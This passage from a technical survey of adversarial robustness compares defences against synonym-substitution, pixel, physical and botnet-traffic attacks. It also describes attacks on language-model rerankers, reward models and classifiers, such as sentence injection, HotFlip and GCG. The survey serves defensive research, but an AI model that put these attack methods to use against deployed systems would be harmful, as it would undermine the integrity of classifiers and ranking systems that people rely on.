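The convex hull of a synonym set consists of every weighted average of the synonyms' vectors. It is a line segment for two words and a triangle for three (unless they lie on one line). *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) argues that this is the best region to train on because it is the smallest convex region that contains every allowed substitute. It is also continuous, so an attack can use gradients to adjust the weights in the average instead of trying words one at a time. In the two-number example, the hull is the segment from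 (1, 0) to (0.4, 0.5). The score $x + y$ stays between 0.9 and 1 along it, and the opposite word lies outside.

Almost every point in the hull is synthetic, since nobody can type a mixture of "film" and "movie", but the hull is useful because its corners are real words. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) trains on points drawn from the hull at random, with a distribution that controls how close they fall to the corners, and then searches from those points for ones that are worse for the model. It also enlarges the hull to include neighbours of neighbours, because the hulls of two related words may barely overlap. The larger hull covers more of the substitutions an attacker might make, but a neighbour's neighbour can have a different meaning from the original word.

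### Certifying every listed substitution

Training on hulls still relies on an attack to find the worst points, and that attack can miss some. Jia and colleagues avoid the search by computing bounds that hold for all substitutions at once. Their method, interval bound propagation, first draws the smallest box around the vectors $v(w')$ of all the words $w'$ in the synonym set $S(w)$, which here includes the original word $w$. For each coordinate $j$, the box runs from $\ell_j$ to $u_j$:

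$$\ell_j = \min_{w' \in S(w)} v(w')_j, \qquad u_j = \max_{w' \in S(w)} v(w')_j$$

In the example, the box runs from 0.4 to 1 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 0.5 in the second, so the score $x + y$ lies between 0.4 and 1.5 everywhere in the box. Both ends are positive, which proves that neither word can flip the label. The score $x - y$ ranges from −0.1 to 1, so the box doesn't prove this for that score.

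The method repeats this calculation for each layer of a neural network. To find the highest possible output of a linear layer, it uses the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative weight. For an increasing function, it applies the function to both ends. For a product of two uncertain quantities, it computes the four products of their end points and keeps the smallest and largest. The last layer gives an upper bound $U$ on the loss under any combination of substitutions. If the bounds on the output allow only the correct label, the text has a certificate.

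The bounds can be much wider than the truth. The lower bound of 0.4 comes from the corner (0.4, 0) of the box, which matches no word, while the lowest score of any real word there is 0.9. This slack builds up over many layers, so Jia and colleagues train the network to keep it small. They minimize

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \big[(1-\kappa)\,L(\theta, x, y) + \kappa\,U(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

where $\kappa$ sets the weight of the bound. Training starts with tiny boxes and gradually enlarges them to full size. A learned layer also rearranges the word vectors before the method draws the boxes, so that the boxes fit the synonym sets more closely. Without that layer, they could certify no more than 52.2% of IMDB reviews in their development set.

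With it, their best network had certificates for 74.2% of test reviews, and its accuracy under a genetic attack was 75.0%, so the true robust accuracy lies between those figures. As a result, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. Checking certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

This is the strongest form of the containment argument, but it covers only the listed substitutions. TextFooler considers up to 50 candidates per word and PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, so both can use words outside a list of eight neighbours. An attacker can also insert words or rephrase the sentence. The lists can include words that aren't synonyms, too, since Chiang and Lee found very few true synonyms among the nearest neighbours in embeddings of this kind.

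Yang and colleagues add that interval bounds are hard to extend to a model as complex as BERT because of their heavy computation and strict requirements. Research on certification continues, and *S-GBT* (2026) still defines its guarantee over nearest neighbours in an embedding space.

### A task in which one robustness excludes another

A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect might train a classifier on several kinds of perturbation together. Tramèr and Boneh prove that in some tasks no single classifier can resist two kinds at once, even if separate classifiers resist each kind well.

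Their task has two equally likely labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input contains one strong feature $x_0$ and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(y,\, 1/\alpha^2), \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1), \qquad \eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(m, s^2)$ is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. If $d = 200$ and $\alpha = 2$, the strong feature averages +1 or −1, depending on the label, and rarely has the wrong sign. Each weak feature averages only +0.14 or −0.14 with a standard deviation of 1, so it is almost useless alone, but the sum of all 200 has the correct sign about 98% of the time.

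The first attacker can add noise of up to $2\eta$, or 0.28, to every feature. This can move the average of each weak feature from +0.14 to −0.14, so that their sum points to the wrong label. A classifier that uses only $x_0$ still errs on at most 8% of inputs.

The other attacker can rotate or shift the image. Tramèr and Boneh treat the features as pixels on a grid, and a small rotation or shift as a rearrangement that can move $x_0$ to any of $N$ positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give $N = 49$. A classifier can resist this attack by ignoring those 49 positions and adding up the remaining weak features, with an error of at most 5%.

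These defences rely on different features, and the theorem shows that no cleverer classifier can combine them. For any classifier, the average of its error rates under the two attacks is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - O(1/\sqrt{N})$$

where the last term shrinks as the number of positions grows. For the numbers above, they estimate a minimum average error of about 42.5%. Guessing would give 50%.

The proof constructs inputs with opposite labels that look alike. Adding the noise to an input labelled +1 leaves its strong feature looking like +1 but makes its weak features look like −1. The features of an input labelled −1 all tend to look like −1, but one of the weak features among the 49 positions probably has a value near +1 by chance, and the shifting attacker can move it to the place of the strong feature. This input then also has one feature that looks like +1 and many that look like −1. Tramèr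 and Boneh show that the two kinds of altered input have almost the same distribution, so a classifier that labels one kind correctly usually mislabels the other.

The theorem does not carry over directly to photographs. Its data are much simpler than real images, with one informative pixel among many interchangeable ones, and its noise budget is just large enough to reverse all the weak features. The result depends heavily on the budgets. In a related theorem, Tramèr and Boneh replace rotations with $L_1$ changes and find that robustness to noise and robustness to $L_1$ changes are again mutually exclusive. But with a noise budget of $1.5\eta$ instead of $2\eta$, a non-linear classifier reaches at least 65% accuracy against the worse of the two attacks, even with a larger $L_1$ budget.

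Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, show a milder conflict. A network trained on $L_\infty$ noise classified 71.0% of images correctly under that noise but only about 9% under rotations and shifts, barely more than the 5.9% of an ordinary network. Training on rotations and shifts gave no robustness to noise. Yet a network trained on both scored 65.7% when the attacker could choose the worse attack for each image, only about five percentage points below the 71.0% that would have been the best possible score without any conflict.

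Even after training on both kinds of perturbation, the network's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% when the attacker combined a smaller rotation or shift with weaker noise. The computation needed for this training also grows in proportion to the number of kinds, since each kind needs its own attack on every image.

### Transfer across image attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested transfer more broadly. They used full-size photographs from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and five kinds of attack at six or seven strengths each, for a total of 32 attacks. Three kinds used the three pixel budgets, the fourth changed the frequency components that JPEG compression stores, and the fifth bent the picture with elastic distortions. The researchers trained networks against each kind at a range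 of strengths and tested them against all 32 attacks.

Robustness to elastic distortions transferred poorly. Training on strong distortions generally improved accuracy against strong elastic attacks but reduced it against every other kind. $L_2$ training did somewhat better than the more common $L_\infty$ training because it gave only slightly less protection against $L_\infty$ attacks and more against everything else.

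They also found that testing at a single strength can mislead. In a companion paper with a similar set-up, a network trained on $L_2$ changes seemed to withstand small elastic distortions but failed against large ones.

That companion paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), measures resistance to six attacks that the defender should not train on: $L_1$ changes, elastic distortions, JPEG changes, and artificial fog, snow and texture patterns whose details the attacker optimizes. The score for each attack is the network's accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack.

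An ordinary network scored 14.0 on average. Training with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4 brightness levels out of 255 raised this to 42.3, which is substantial transfer. Increasing the budget to 32 lowered the average to 31.8, even though it raised the score against $L_\infty$ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83.9% to 70.8%. A defender who tested only with $L_\infty$ attacks would have chosen one of the larger budgets and ended up with less protection against the other six attacks.

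The best $L_2$ training reached 50.7. Training on $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ together took twice the computation and reached 50.9.

For a 2023 revision of this paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues assembled nineteen attacks, designing eighteen of them themselves, and chose eight as the core of a larger benchmark. The core includes elastic distortions, adapted from earlier work. All eight attacks optimize the settings of a visual effect instead of individual pixels. "Wood" overlays rings like those in timber, "glitch" shifts the colours in horizontal bars, and "kaleidoscope" covers the picture with coloured polygons. The researchers checked with human participants that the pictures remained recognizable at the strength used. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly by three versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, and by DINOv2, a much larger model without adversarial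 training.

| Attack | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, $L_\infty$ training | ResNet-50, $L_2$ training | DINOv2, large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 86.1 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.0 | 38.9 | 34.1 | 15.3 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 14.3 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 42.6 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 39.7 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 17.7 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 46.2 |
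| Pixelation | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 17.2 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| Texture (Gabor) | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 29.9 |
| Average of the eight core attacks | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 27.7 |

Training ResNet-50 to resist pixel perturbations helped against most of the core attacks but barely against kaleidoscope and texture patterns, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 20 percentage points or more. DINOv2 had the highest average without any such training. The comparison is not fair, because DINOv2 is far larger and learned from much more data, but its results show that resistance to $L_\infty$ attacks is a poor guide to resistance to other kinds.

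These attacks produce valid images that anyone could upload, but they are still developed in the laboratory and need full access to the model. Xu and colleagues alter an image's style through a network's internal features, and they likewise report that defences against pixel changes offer little protection.

### Eyeglasses and stickers

Physical attacks are closer to what an attacker would do. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested two well-known ones. In the first, the attacker wears eyeglass frames with a printed pattern to fool a face-recognition system, and in the second, the attacker puts stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier mislabels it as a different sign. They added the frames and stickers to digital images, which makes the attacks somewhat stronger than physical versions, which have to work after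 printing and from different viewpoints.

The face-recognition network had to tell ten people apart. Wu and colleagues hardened it with PGD, using $L_\infty$ budgets of 4 and 8 brightness levels out of 255. The best version classified fewer than 40% of faces correctly under strong eyeglass attacks, and its accuracy on unaltered faces was under 70%, about 20 percentage points below the original network's. On stop signs, most hardened versions did at best slightly better than the original, and even the best one was less than 50% accurate under stronger attacks. The sign test used only 40 images, so small differences between versions mean little.

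A mismatch between the attacks is a more likely cause than a failure to learn from PGD, because the same networks were much more robust to the pixel attacks they had trained on. The eyeglass frames cover only 6.5% of the pixels but can change those pixels by any amount. PGD training covers changes to every pixel, but only by a few brightness levels. Realistic attacks of this kind therefore lie outside the set of changes used in training, as the synonym did in the two-number example.

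Wu and colleagues then trained on a different synthetic attack, in which the attacker places a small rectangle anywhere in the image and fills it with an arbitrary pattern. They report that this training gave high robustness to the physical attacks they studied, even though real attackers need not use such rectangles. Eyeglass frames are not rectangles, so strict containment cannot explain the whole result. Training on roughly the right kind of change, large but confined to a small area, seems to have been enough.

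### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies often test something narrower than transfer to a new kind of attack. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) adds trained tokens to DINOv2 to defend it against PGD, then tests it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks. The large version's accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 1.8% to 60.1%. But AutoAttack also makes small pixel changes, so this mostly tests robustness to a better search for the same kind of perturbation. The paper also describes the attacks as crafted on the original DINOv2 models. If the test reused those attacked images on the defended models, robustness to attacks crafted on the defended models could be much lower, as it was for Si and colleagues' retrained BERT.

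*Generalist++* (2025) tests adversarially trained networks on image corruptions that were not in their training. A network with standard adversarial training classifies 75.2% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly. This is an easier test than an unforeseen attack because nobody has chosen the corruption to fool that network. Kaufmann and colleagues found that their visual effects did only moderate harm until they optimized the effects against the model.

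Other work tries to detect attacked images instead of classifying them correctly. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trains a detector on a single gradient attack, FGSM, and measures its macro-F1, a score that reflects both missed attacks and false alarms. The detector averaged 99.25% on other gradient attacks and scored 84.39% on TIPIM, an attack that the paper groups with physical perturbations. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tests detectors on adversarial patches, including patches unlike those in the training data. These patches are printed stickers that can make a classifier misread any object. The paper notes that most networks fine-tuned for this task in earlier work generalized poorly.

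## Experiments with text classifiers

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared character edits with synonym substitution as training material for the same text classifier. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative (Rotten Tomatoes), detecting offensive tweets (Tweet Offensive) and sorting AG News items by topic. They trained the unhardened copy for five ordinary passes through the data. They trained the two hardened copies for one ordinary pass and then four passes on adversarial examples only, with one example per text in each pass. DeepWordBug generated the character edits for one copy, and TextFooler generated the synonym substitutions for the other. The tests used TextFooler and PWWS, a synonym attack that was not used to train either copy.

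| Task | Hardened with | Unaltered texts (%) | Under TextFooler (%) | Under PWWS (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotten Tomatoes | nothing | 83.68 | 5.49 | 12.22 |
| | DeepWordBug | 83.4 | 9.34 | 19.57 |
| | TextFooler | 80.49 | 17.72 | 27.51 |
| Tweet Offensive | nothing | 81.04 | 11.56 | 18.45 |
| | DeepWordBug | 77.11 | 19.2 | 28.01 |
| | TextFooler | 78.47 | 43.21 | 44.95 |
| AG News | nothing | 89.6 | 16.07 | 32.37 |
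| | DeepWordBug | 89.8 | 17.29 | 39.87 |
| | TextFooler | 89.9 | 26.14 | 45.72 |

Hardening with character edits helped in every case, but hardening with synonyms helped more. The largest gap between the two was 24.01 points, on Tweet Offensive against TextFooler, where robust accuracy was 11.56% without hardening, 19.2% after character edits and 43.21% after synonyms. The paper's text gives the largest gap as 16.94 points, but that is the figure for PWWS on the same task.

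Part of the gap arises because the copy trained on TextFooler was also tested against it. PWWS, another synonym attack, is a fairer test because neither copy had trained on it. TextFooler training also protected against PWWS, and training on character edits produced 36% to 56% as much improvement. Against TextFooler itself, the figure was 12% to 31%.

Some of these differences are small. On AG News, hardening with character edits raised accuracy against TextFooler by 1.2 points, which could be chance with 1,000 test texts. Hardening also lowered accuracy on unaltered tweets and reviews by up to about four points. None of the classifiers became robust in any ordinary sense. Even after training on TextFooler, the review classifier got only 17.7% of TextFooler's examples right.

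Training on more DeepWordBug examples did not make up for their weakness. Dyrmishi and colleagues extended the character-edit training from 5 passes to 20, roughly quadrupling the number of examples. Robust accuracy fluctuated but did not reach the level of the five-pass TextFooler training on any task. The 20-pass training took about as much computing time as the TextFooler training, because a TextFooler example takes nearly five times as long to compute as a DeepWordBug one. Character edits probably did worse because they reach only part of the region where synonym attacks find their examples.

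### Perturbing word embeddings

Embedding perturbations are even less realistic than misspellings, because nobody can type them, but they did better than realistic examples in the largest benchmark of text defences.

The best-known method of this kind, *FreeLB* (2019), moves word embeddings in the direction that raises the loss, as PGD does. It also trains on the intermediate points of the search, which requires no extra computation because the search has already produced them. It was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary text rather than to defend against attacks.

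*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven defences for BERT and held every attack to the same limits. An attack could consider at most 50 replacements per word and make at most 50 queries per word of text. It could change up to 30% of the words in an AG News item and 10% in the much longer IMDB reviews, and the altered text's similarity to the original had to stay above a fixed threshold. The table shows seven of the defences.

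| Defence | AG News, unaltered (%) | AG News, TextFooler (%) | AG News, BERT-Attack (%) | IMDB, TextFooler (%) | IMDB, BERT-Attack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Adding examples from a known attack | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| PGD on embeddings | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 39.9 |
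| DNE (synonym hulls) | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| ASCC (synonym hulls) | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| SAFER (random synonyms) | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 38.5 |

FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' own variant. It removes FreeLB's limit on the length of the perturbation and takes more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. The perturbation still cannot grow without bound, because each step has a length of at most $\alpha$, and so after $t$ steps

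$$\|\delta_t\| \le t\alpha$$

Without a limit on distance, the number of steps determines how far the search can go. With the usual limit of 0.01, FreeLB scored 30.5% against TextFooler on AG News. The score rose to 36.1% with a limit of 0.1 and to 45.8% with a limit of 1, the same as with no limit. The usual limit was evidently too small for the search to reach most synonyms.

In the two-number example, any circle around the original word that contained the synonym also contained the opposite word. BERT's embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which probably makes it easier to include synonyms without including opposites, and FreeLB++ lost no accuracy on unaltered texts. But both ordinary and robust accuracy eventually fell as Li and colleagues added more steps, so there is still a limit.

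Here a synthetic method beat training on realistic examples by 13 points against TextFooler on AG News and by 26 on IMDB, which seems to contradict the DistilBERT experiment. But the two defences also differ in how they train. FreeLB++ computes new perturbations against the current model at every update, while the other defence adds ready-made examples to the training data. Li and colleagues also tuned FreeLB++ themselves but mostly took the settings for rival methods from the original papers. The result shows that embedding perturbations can transfer well to synonym attacks, but not that they are better training material than synonyms. A fair test of that would generate new synonym attacks throughout training.

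### Fresh synonym attacks during training

Training on a fixed set of synonym-substitution examples can do little to make a classifier more robust. In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked a convolutional network with PWWS to generate adversarial examples equal in number to a tenth of the training set, then retrained the network on the original and adversarial examples together. Accuracy under PWWS rose from 4.4% to 5.3% on IMDB and from 37.5% to 52.0% on AG News.

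Wang and colleagues instead used their fast attack FGPM to generate new examples throughout training. They first tried plain adversarial training, which weights the loss on the original text and on its altered version equally. Their convolutional network for AG News then classified 77.0% of texts correctly under PWWS, compared with the same 37.5% without hardening. This is 25 points more than the retrained network scored, even though the training examples came from FGPM rather than PWWS.

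Their full method, ATFL, adds a third term:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|F(x) - F(x_{\text{adv}})\|$$

Here $F$ is the list of scores the network gives the possible labels before converting them to probabilities. The last term penalizes the network for scoring the two versions differently, even if both get the right label. Adding this term raised accuracy under PWWS to 88.0%, compared with 89.0% on the same texts unaltered. Other refinements borrowed from image classifiers hurt accuracy. With one called TRADES, accuracy was 33.5%, lower than with no hardening.

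These scores come from only 200 texts per dataset, so the one-point drop under attack amounts to two texts. ATFL also slows training. One pass through the IMDB training data takes about 15 minutes for a convolutional network, compared with one minute for ordinary training.

### Defences built on synonym lists

Several other defences start from a list of synonyms for each word and try to make the classifier treat them alike.

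*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* trains on the convex hull of each synonym list. Its method, ASCC, uses gradient steps to find the most damaging weighted average of the synonyms' vectors and trains the network on it. A penalty on the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, pushes most of the weight onto a single word. This keeps the synthetic point close to something an attacker could type. In one test, accuracy under PWWS was 61.6% without the penalty and 75.7% with it, so making the training points more realistic improved the protection. *Less is More* (2023) uses the same hulls but replaces the gradient with word frequencies, shifting weight towards substitutes that make the text's wording rarer.

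On IMDB, a recurrent network trained with ASCC scored 77.1% under PWWS, compared with 0.2% for one trained without a defense. A network trained on embedding perturbations of a fixed length scored only 11.7%. In Li and colleagues' benchmark the order was reversed, and PGD on embeddings, FreeLB and FreeLB++ all scored higher than ASCC on IMDB. The two studies used different networks and also gave the defender different information, as the next part explains.

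A simpler approach, the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) of Wang, Jin and colleagues, gives synonyms the same code before the text reaches the network. It goes through the vocabulary from the most common word to the rarest. Each word without a code takes the code of its nearest encoded synonym, or becomes a new code if it has no such synonym. SEM then gives that code to any of the word's synonyms that still lack one. Words that already have a code keep it, which stops neighbouring groups of synonyms from merging. The network then trains in the ordinary way on the encoded text. An attack that replaces a word with another that has the same code doesn't change the network's input.

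Yang and colleagues keep the words distinct but adjust their vectors during training. Their method, FTML, pulls each word towards its synonyms and pushes randomly chosen words away from it until they are a set distance away. They compared it with the other methods, using the same synonym lists of at most eight words throughout. The table gives their results for a convolutional network on IMDB.

| Defence | Unaltered texts (%) | Under PWWS (%) | Minutes per training pass |
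| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.7 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Interval bounds | 81.7 | 75.9 | 1 |
| ATFL (fast synonym attack) | 85.0 | 63.6 | 15 |
| SEM (shared codes) | 87.6 | 62.2 | 1 |
| ASCC (hulls) | 84.8 | 74.0 | 2 |
| FTML (adjusted vectors) | 88.1 | 81.1 | 1 |

The gains are far larger than any in the DistilBERT experiment. FTML also worked on BERT, where it scored 81.2% under the PWWS attack. It added a minute to an 11-minute training pass, while ASCC took 100 minutes.

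### Why these defences look stronger than they are

In Yang and colleagues' tests, the attack drew its substitutes from the same lists that the defences used. Suppose a defender's list for "film" contains "movie" and "picture". Training then covers every substitute available to the attack, but a real attacker could write "flick", which isn't on the list.

Li and colleagues measured the effect on AG News by running three defences twice, once with the attacker's synonym list and once with a list built from different embeddings. An undefended BERT scored 19.1% against TextFooler. SAFER, which averages the model's scores over many copies of the text with random synonyms swapped in, scored 46.6% with the attacker's list and 31.8% with the other list. The Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) fell from 44.9% to 28.7%, and ASCC from 39.0% to 28.2%. Without the attacker's list, each defence lost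 more than half of its improvement over the undefended model.

Even the lower figures may overstate how well the defences work, because the attacker's and defender's synonym lists overlapped heavily. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also had an entry in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. A person choosing words freely might use fewer synonyms from the defender's list.

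Giving the attacker a longer list of substitutes has a similar effect. Wang, Jin and colleagues reported that BERT with SEM scored 89.3% on IMDB under PWWS. Yang and colleagues repeated the test and got 72.3%. They attribute the drop to allowing the attack up to eight substitutes per word instead of four.

FTML also depends on which words it covers. It can adjust the distance between two words only if each has its own vector, but BERT splits rare words into pieces, so Yang and colleagues added whole words to BERT's vocabulary. Accuracy under PWWS was 64.7% with the 30,000 most common words covered and 81.2% with 50,000.

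Li and colleagues did not test ATFL, SEM or FTML with separate lists, so these studies don't show how much of those defences' improvement would remain if the lists were separate. Newer work has kept the old assumption, with *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* both certifying the model only over a fixed set of nearest neighbours for each word.

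Li and colleagues found another source of inflated scores in defences that combine a model's outputs on many altered copies of a text. With the same underlying model, SAFER's accuracy against TextFooler is 31.8% when it averages the model's scores and 78.6% when it counts votes for each label. TextFooler chooses which word to replace by measuring small changes in confidence, and voting hides those changes when nearly every copy gets the same label. Without them the search fails, much as PGD fails when a network's gradients vanish. An attack that needed only the final label might do better.

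### Text scoring models

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tests transfer more widely, on text scoring models, which give a text a number instead of a label. It studies retrievers, which search a large collection for passages relevant to a query; rerankers, which put the retrieved passages in order; and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during its training. An attack on a ranking succeeds if it moves an irrelevant passage to first place.

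They hardened each model in several ways. Crude edits insert, delete or swap characters and words, HotFlip uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, PGD perturbs embeddings, and injection training inserts unrelated sentences into the texts. They then attacked every model with crude edits, HotFlip, and word swaps proposed by a gap-filling language model, and counted how many edits each attack needed, recording 512 if the attack failed. For sentence injection, they counted how often an unrelated sentence, such as an advertisement, raised a relevant passage's score. The table gives the results for rerankers at medium training strength.

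| Training | Crude edits needed | HotFlip swaps needed | Language-model swaps needed | Injection succeeds (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1 |
| Crude edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0 |
| HotFlip | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8 |
| PGD | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1 |
| Injection | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2 |
| All four | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3 |

Training on crude edits more than doubled the number of crude edits an attacker needed, and it raised the number of language-model swaps needed by about 30%. Robustness therefore transferred partially from nonsense strings to fairly readable text, as in the DistilBERT experiment. PGD barely helped against language-model swaps, probably because Tamber and colleagues used only a single step and set its medium size by the loss on unaltered texts. FreeLB++ took up to 30 steps.

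Training on edits or embeddings gave no useful protection against injection, which is also the easiest of these attacks for an ordinary person to carry out, since anyone who can edit a web page can add a sentence to it. Injection training almost eliminated the problem but left rerankers slightly weaker against the other attacks. For reward models, by contrast, it raised the number of crude edits needed from 98 to 163, more than PGD did.

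Hardening made the attacks longer but seldom stopped them. Language-model swaps still succeeded against more than 90% of passages for every reranker in the table. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 steps with 256 candidates at each, and they warn that a smaller search makes hardened models look much safer. On a retriever, hardening seemed to reduce the success rate of crude edits far more when they cut the search to 128 steps with 64 candidates.

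Making this many edits can also change what a passage is about. In one example, a text about trees rose to first place for a question about caffeine after 113 language-model swaps, but by then it mentioned coffee and stimulation. Some attacks counted as successes may therefore have made the passage slightly relevant.

A chatbot trained on a reward model's ratings drifts towards any answers the reward model overrates, even when no one designs an attack. Tamber and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter chatbot with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model hardened in all four ways. A separate language model compared their answers and judged those from the chatbot trained with the hardened model better in 46% of cases and those from the other chatbot better in 40% to 43%, depending on the training settings. The difference is modest but statistically significant, and the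 hardened reward model had not been trained on the chatbot's own exploits.

### Classifiers built from large language models

Larger models may benefit less from crude synthetic examples. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) trained classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models in many sizes, on texts followed by random tokens. It then attacked them with GCG, which uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the classifier err. The training helped small models more than large ones. The paper suggests that small models rely on simpler cues, so some strange endings are enough to improve them, while large models need more sophisticated examples. Both the random-token attack and GCG add gibberish, which a spam filter might encounter but a human reader would notice.

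Larger models are not reliably more robust either. Tamber and colleagues compared reward models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from one family. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and sentence injection succeeded more often as model size increased.

Recent synonym attacks have been adapted to models that return words instead of probabilities. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) modifies TextFooler so that it needs only the confidence that a model states in its answer. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses cooperating language models to rewrite texts so that they keep their meaning but mislead zero-shot classifiers, which are general language models given only an instruction and the text to classify. These classifiers are not trained for the task, so to harden one, a defender would have to fine-tune the model first or add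 protection outside it.

*CluCERT* (2025) opens with an example in which a small synonym change flips a large language model's judgement of sentiment. It certifies answers by combining the model's responses to many altered copies of the text. It removes unimportant words and chooses substitutes using WordNet and embedding similarity. PWWS and TextFooler use similar sources, so testing against either attack would again give the defence a list of substitutes much like the attacker's.

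## Experiments with botnet traffic and Windows malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues repeated their comparison on two security tasks. Synthetic examples completely protected botnet detectors but gave a malware detector almost no protection.

### Botnet traffic

The botnet data come from CTU-13, a labelled collection of traffic recorded at a Czech university. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a neural network to detect each of three bots, Neris, Rbot and Virut, and tested each network on a recording not used in training. The networks use 756 features that summarize a machine's traffic on common ports over one minute, such as the total bytes sent on port 443. An attacker who adds traffic can change 432 of these features. The botnet detector that Chernikova and Oprea attacked with FENCE uses the same 756 features.

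Dyrmishi and colleagues trained one copy of each network on PGD examples and another on FENCE examples, computing new examples throughout training. Both attacks could move an input a straight-line distance of up to 12. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1 after scaling, so an attack could move one feature by 12 standard deviations or all 432 by about 0.58 each. They then ran FENCE against every copy, with 100 steps instead of the 5 used in training.

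The table also gives each detector's AUC on unaltered traffic. This is the probability that the detector scores a random botnet example higher than a random normal one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Bot | Hardened with | AUC, unaltered traffic (%) | Robust accuracy under FENCE (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neris | nothing | 97.54 | 0.00 |
| | PGD | 97.30 | 100 |
| | FENCE | 96.61 | 100 |
| Rbot | nothing | 63.52 | 84.85 |
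| | PGD | 63.52 | 100 |
| | FENCE | 59.64 | 100 |
| Virut | nothing | 79.96 | 70.84 |
| | PGD | 78.75 | 100 |
| | FENCE | 71.91 | 100 |

PGD training worked as well as FENCE training on all three bots, although none of the PGD examples satisfied the rules of network traffic. PGD training also reduced ordinary detection less. On Virut, it lowered the AUC by about 1 point, compared with 8 points for FENCE training.

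The containment argument predicts this result. FENCE edits the same feature vector as PGD, apparently within the same budget, so every vector FENCE can reach lies inside the region that PGD training is meant to cover. PGD training also covers vectors that no real traffic could produce, but this did no harm here.

### How strong is the botnet result?

Most of the evidence comes from Neris. The unhardened Rbot and Virut detectors already withstood 85% and 71% of FENCE attacks, so hardening could add only 15 and 29 points. Both were also weak detectors, especially the one for Rbot, whose AUC was not far above guessing. The test samples are probably small too. Botnet traffic makes up 0.74% of the Neris and Virut data and 0.25% of the Rbot data. If the test recordings have the same shares, they contain about 400 Neris examples, 120 Rbot examples and fewer than 40 Virut examples.

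Robust accuracy here covers only botnet traffic, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. The AUC might not reveal an increase in false alarms, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If hardening raised every score by the same amount, false alarms would increase but the AUC would stay the same. False alarms matter when nearly all traffic is normal. On the Neris test data, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 550 false alarms, more than the number of botnet examples.

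A perfect score against a gradient-based attack could also indicate gradient masking, as in Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifier. FENCE uses the gradient to choose which feature to change, so it can fail against a network whose gradients are uninformative. Running a gradient-free attack on the PGD-trained detectors would test this.

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021), which introduced the gradient-free attack MoEvA2, gives some indirect reassurance. On CTU-13, MoEvA2's success rate against a neural network fell from 100% to 0.8% after the network was retrained on examples from MoEvA2, even though the attack had four times the budget used for the defence. Botnet detectors can therefore become robust to an attack that doesn't use gradients. But the result may depend partly on the dataset, because MoEvA2 still worked after similar retraining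 on a set of loan data.

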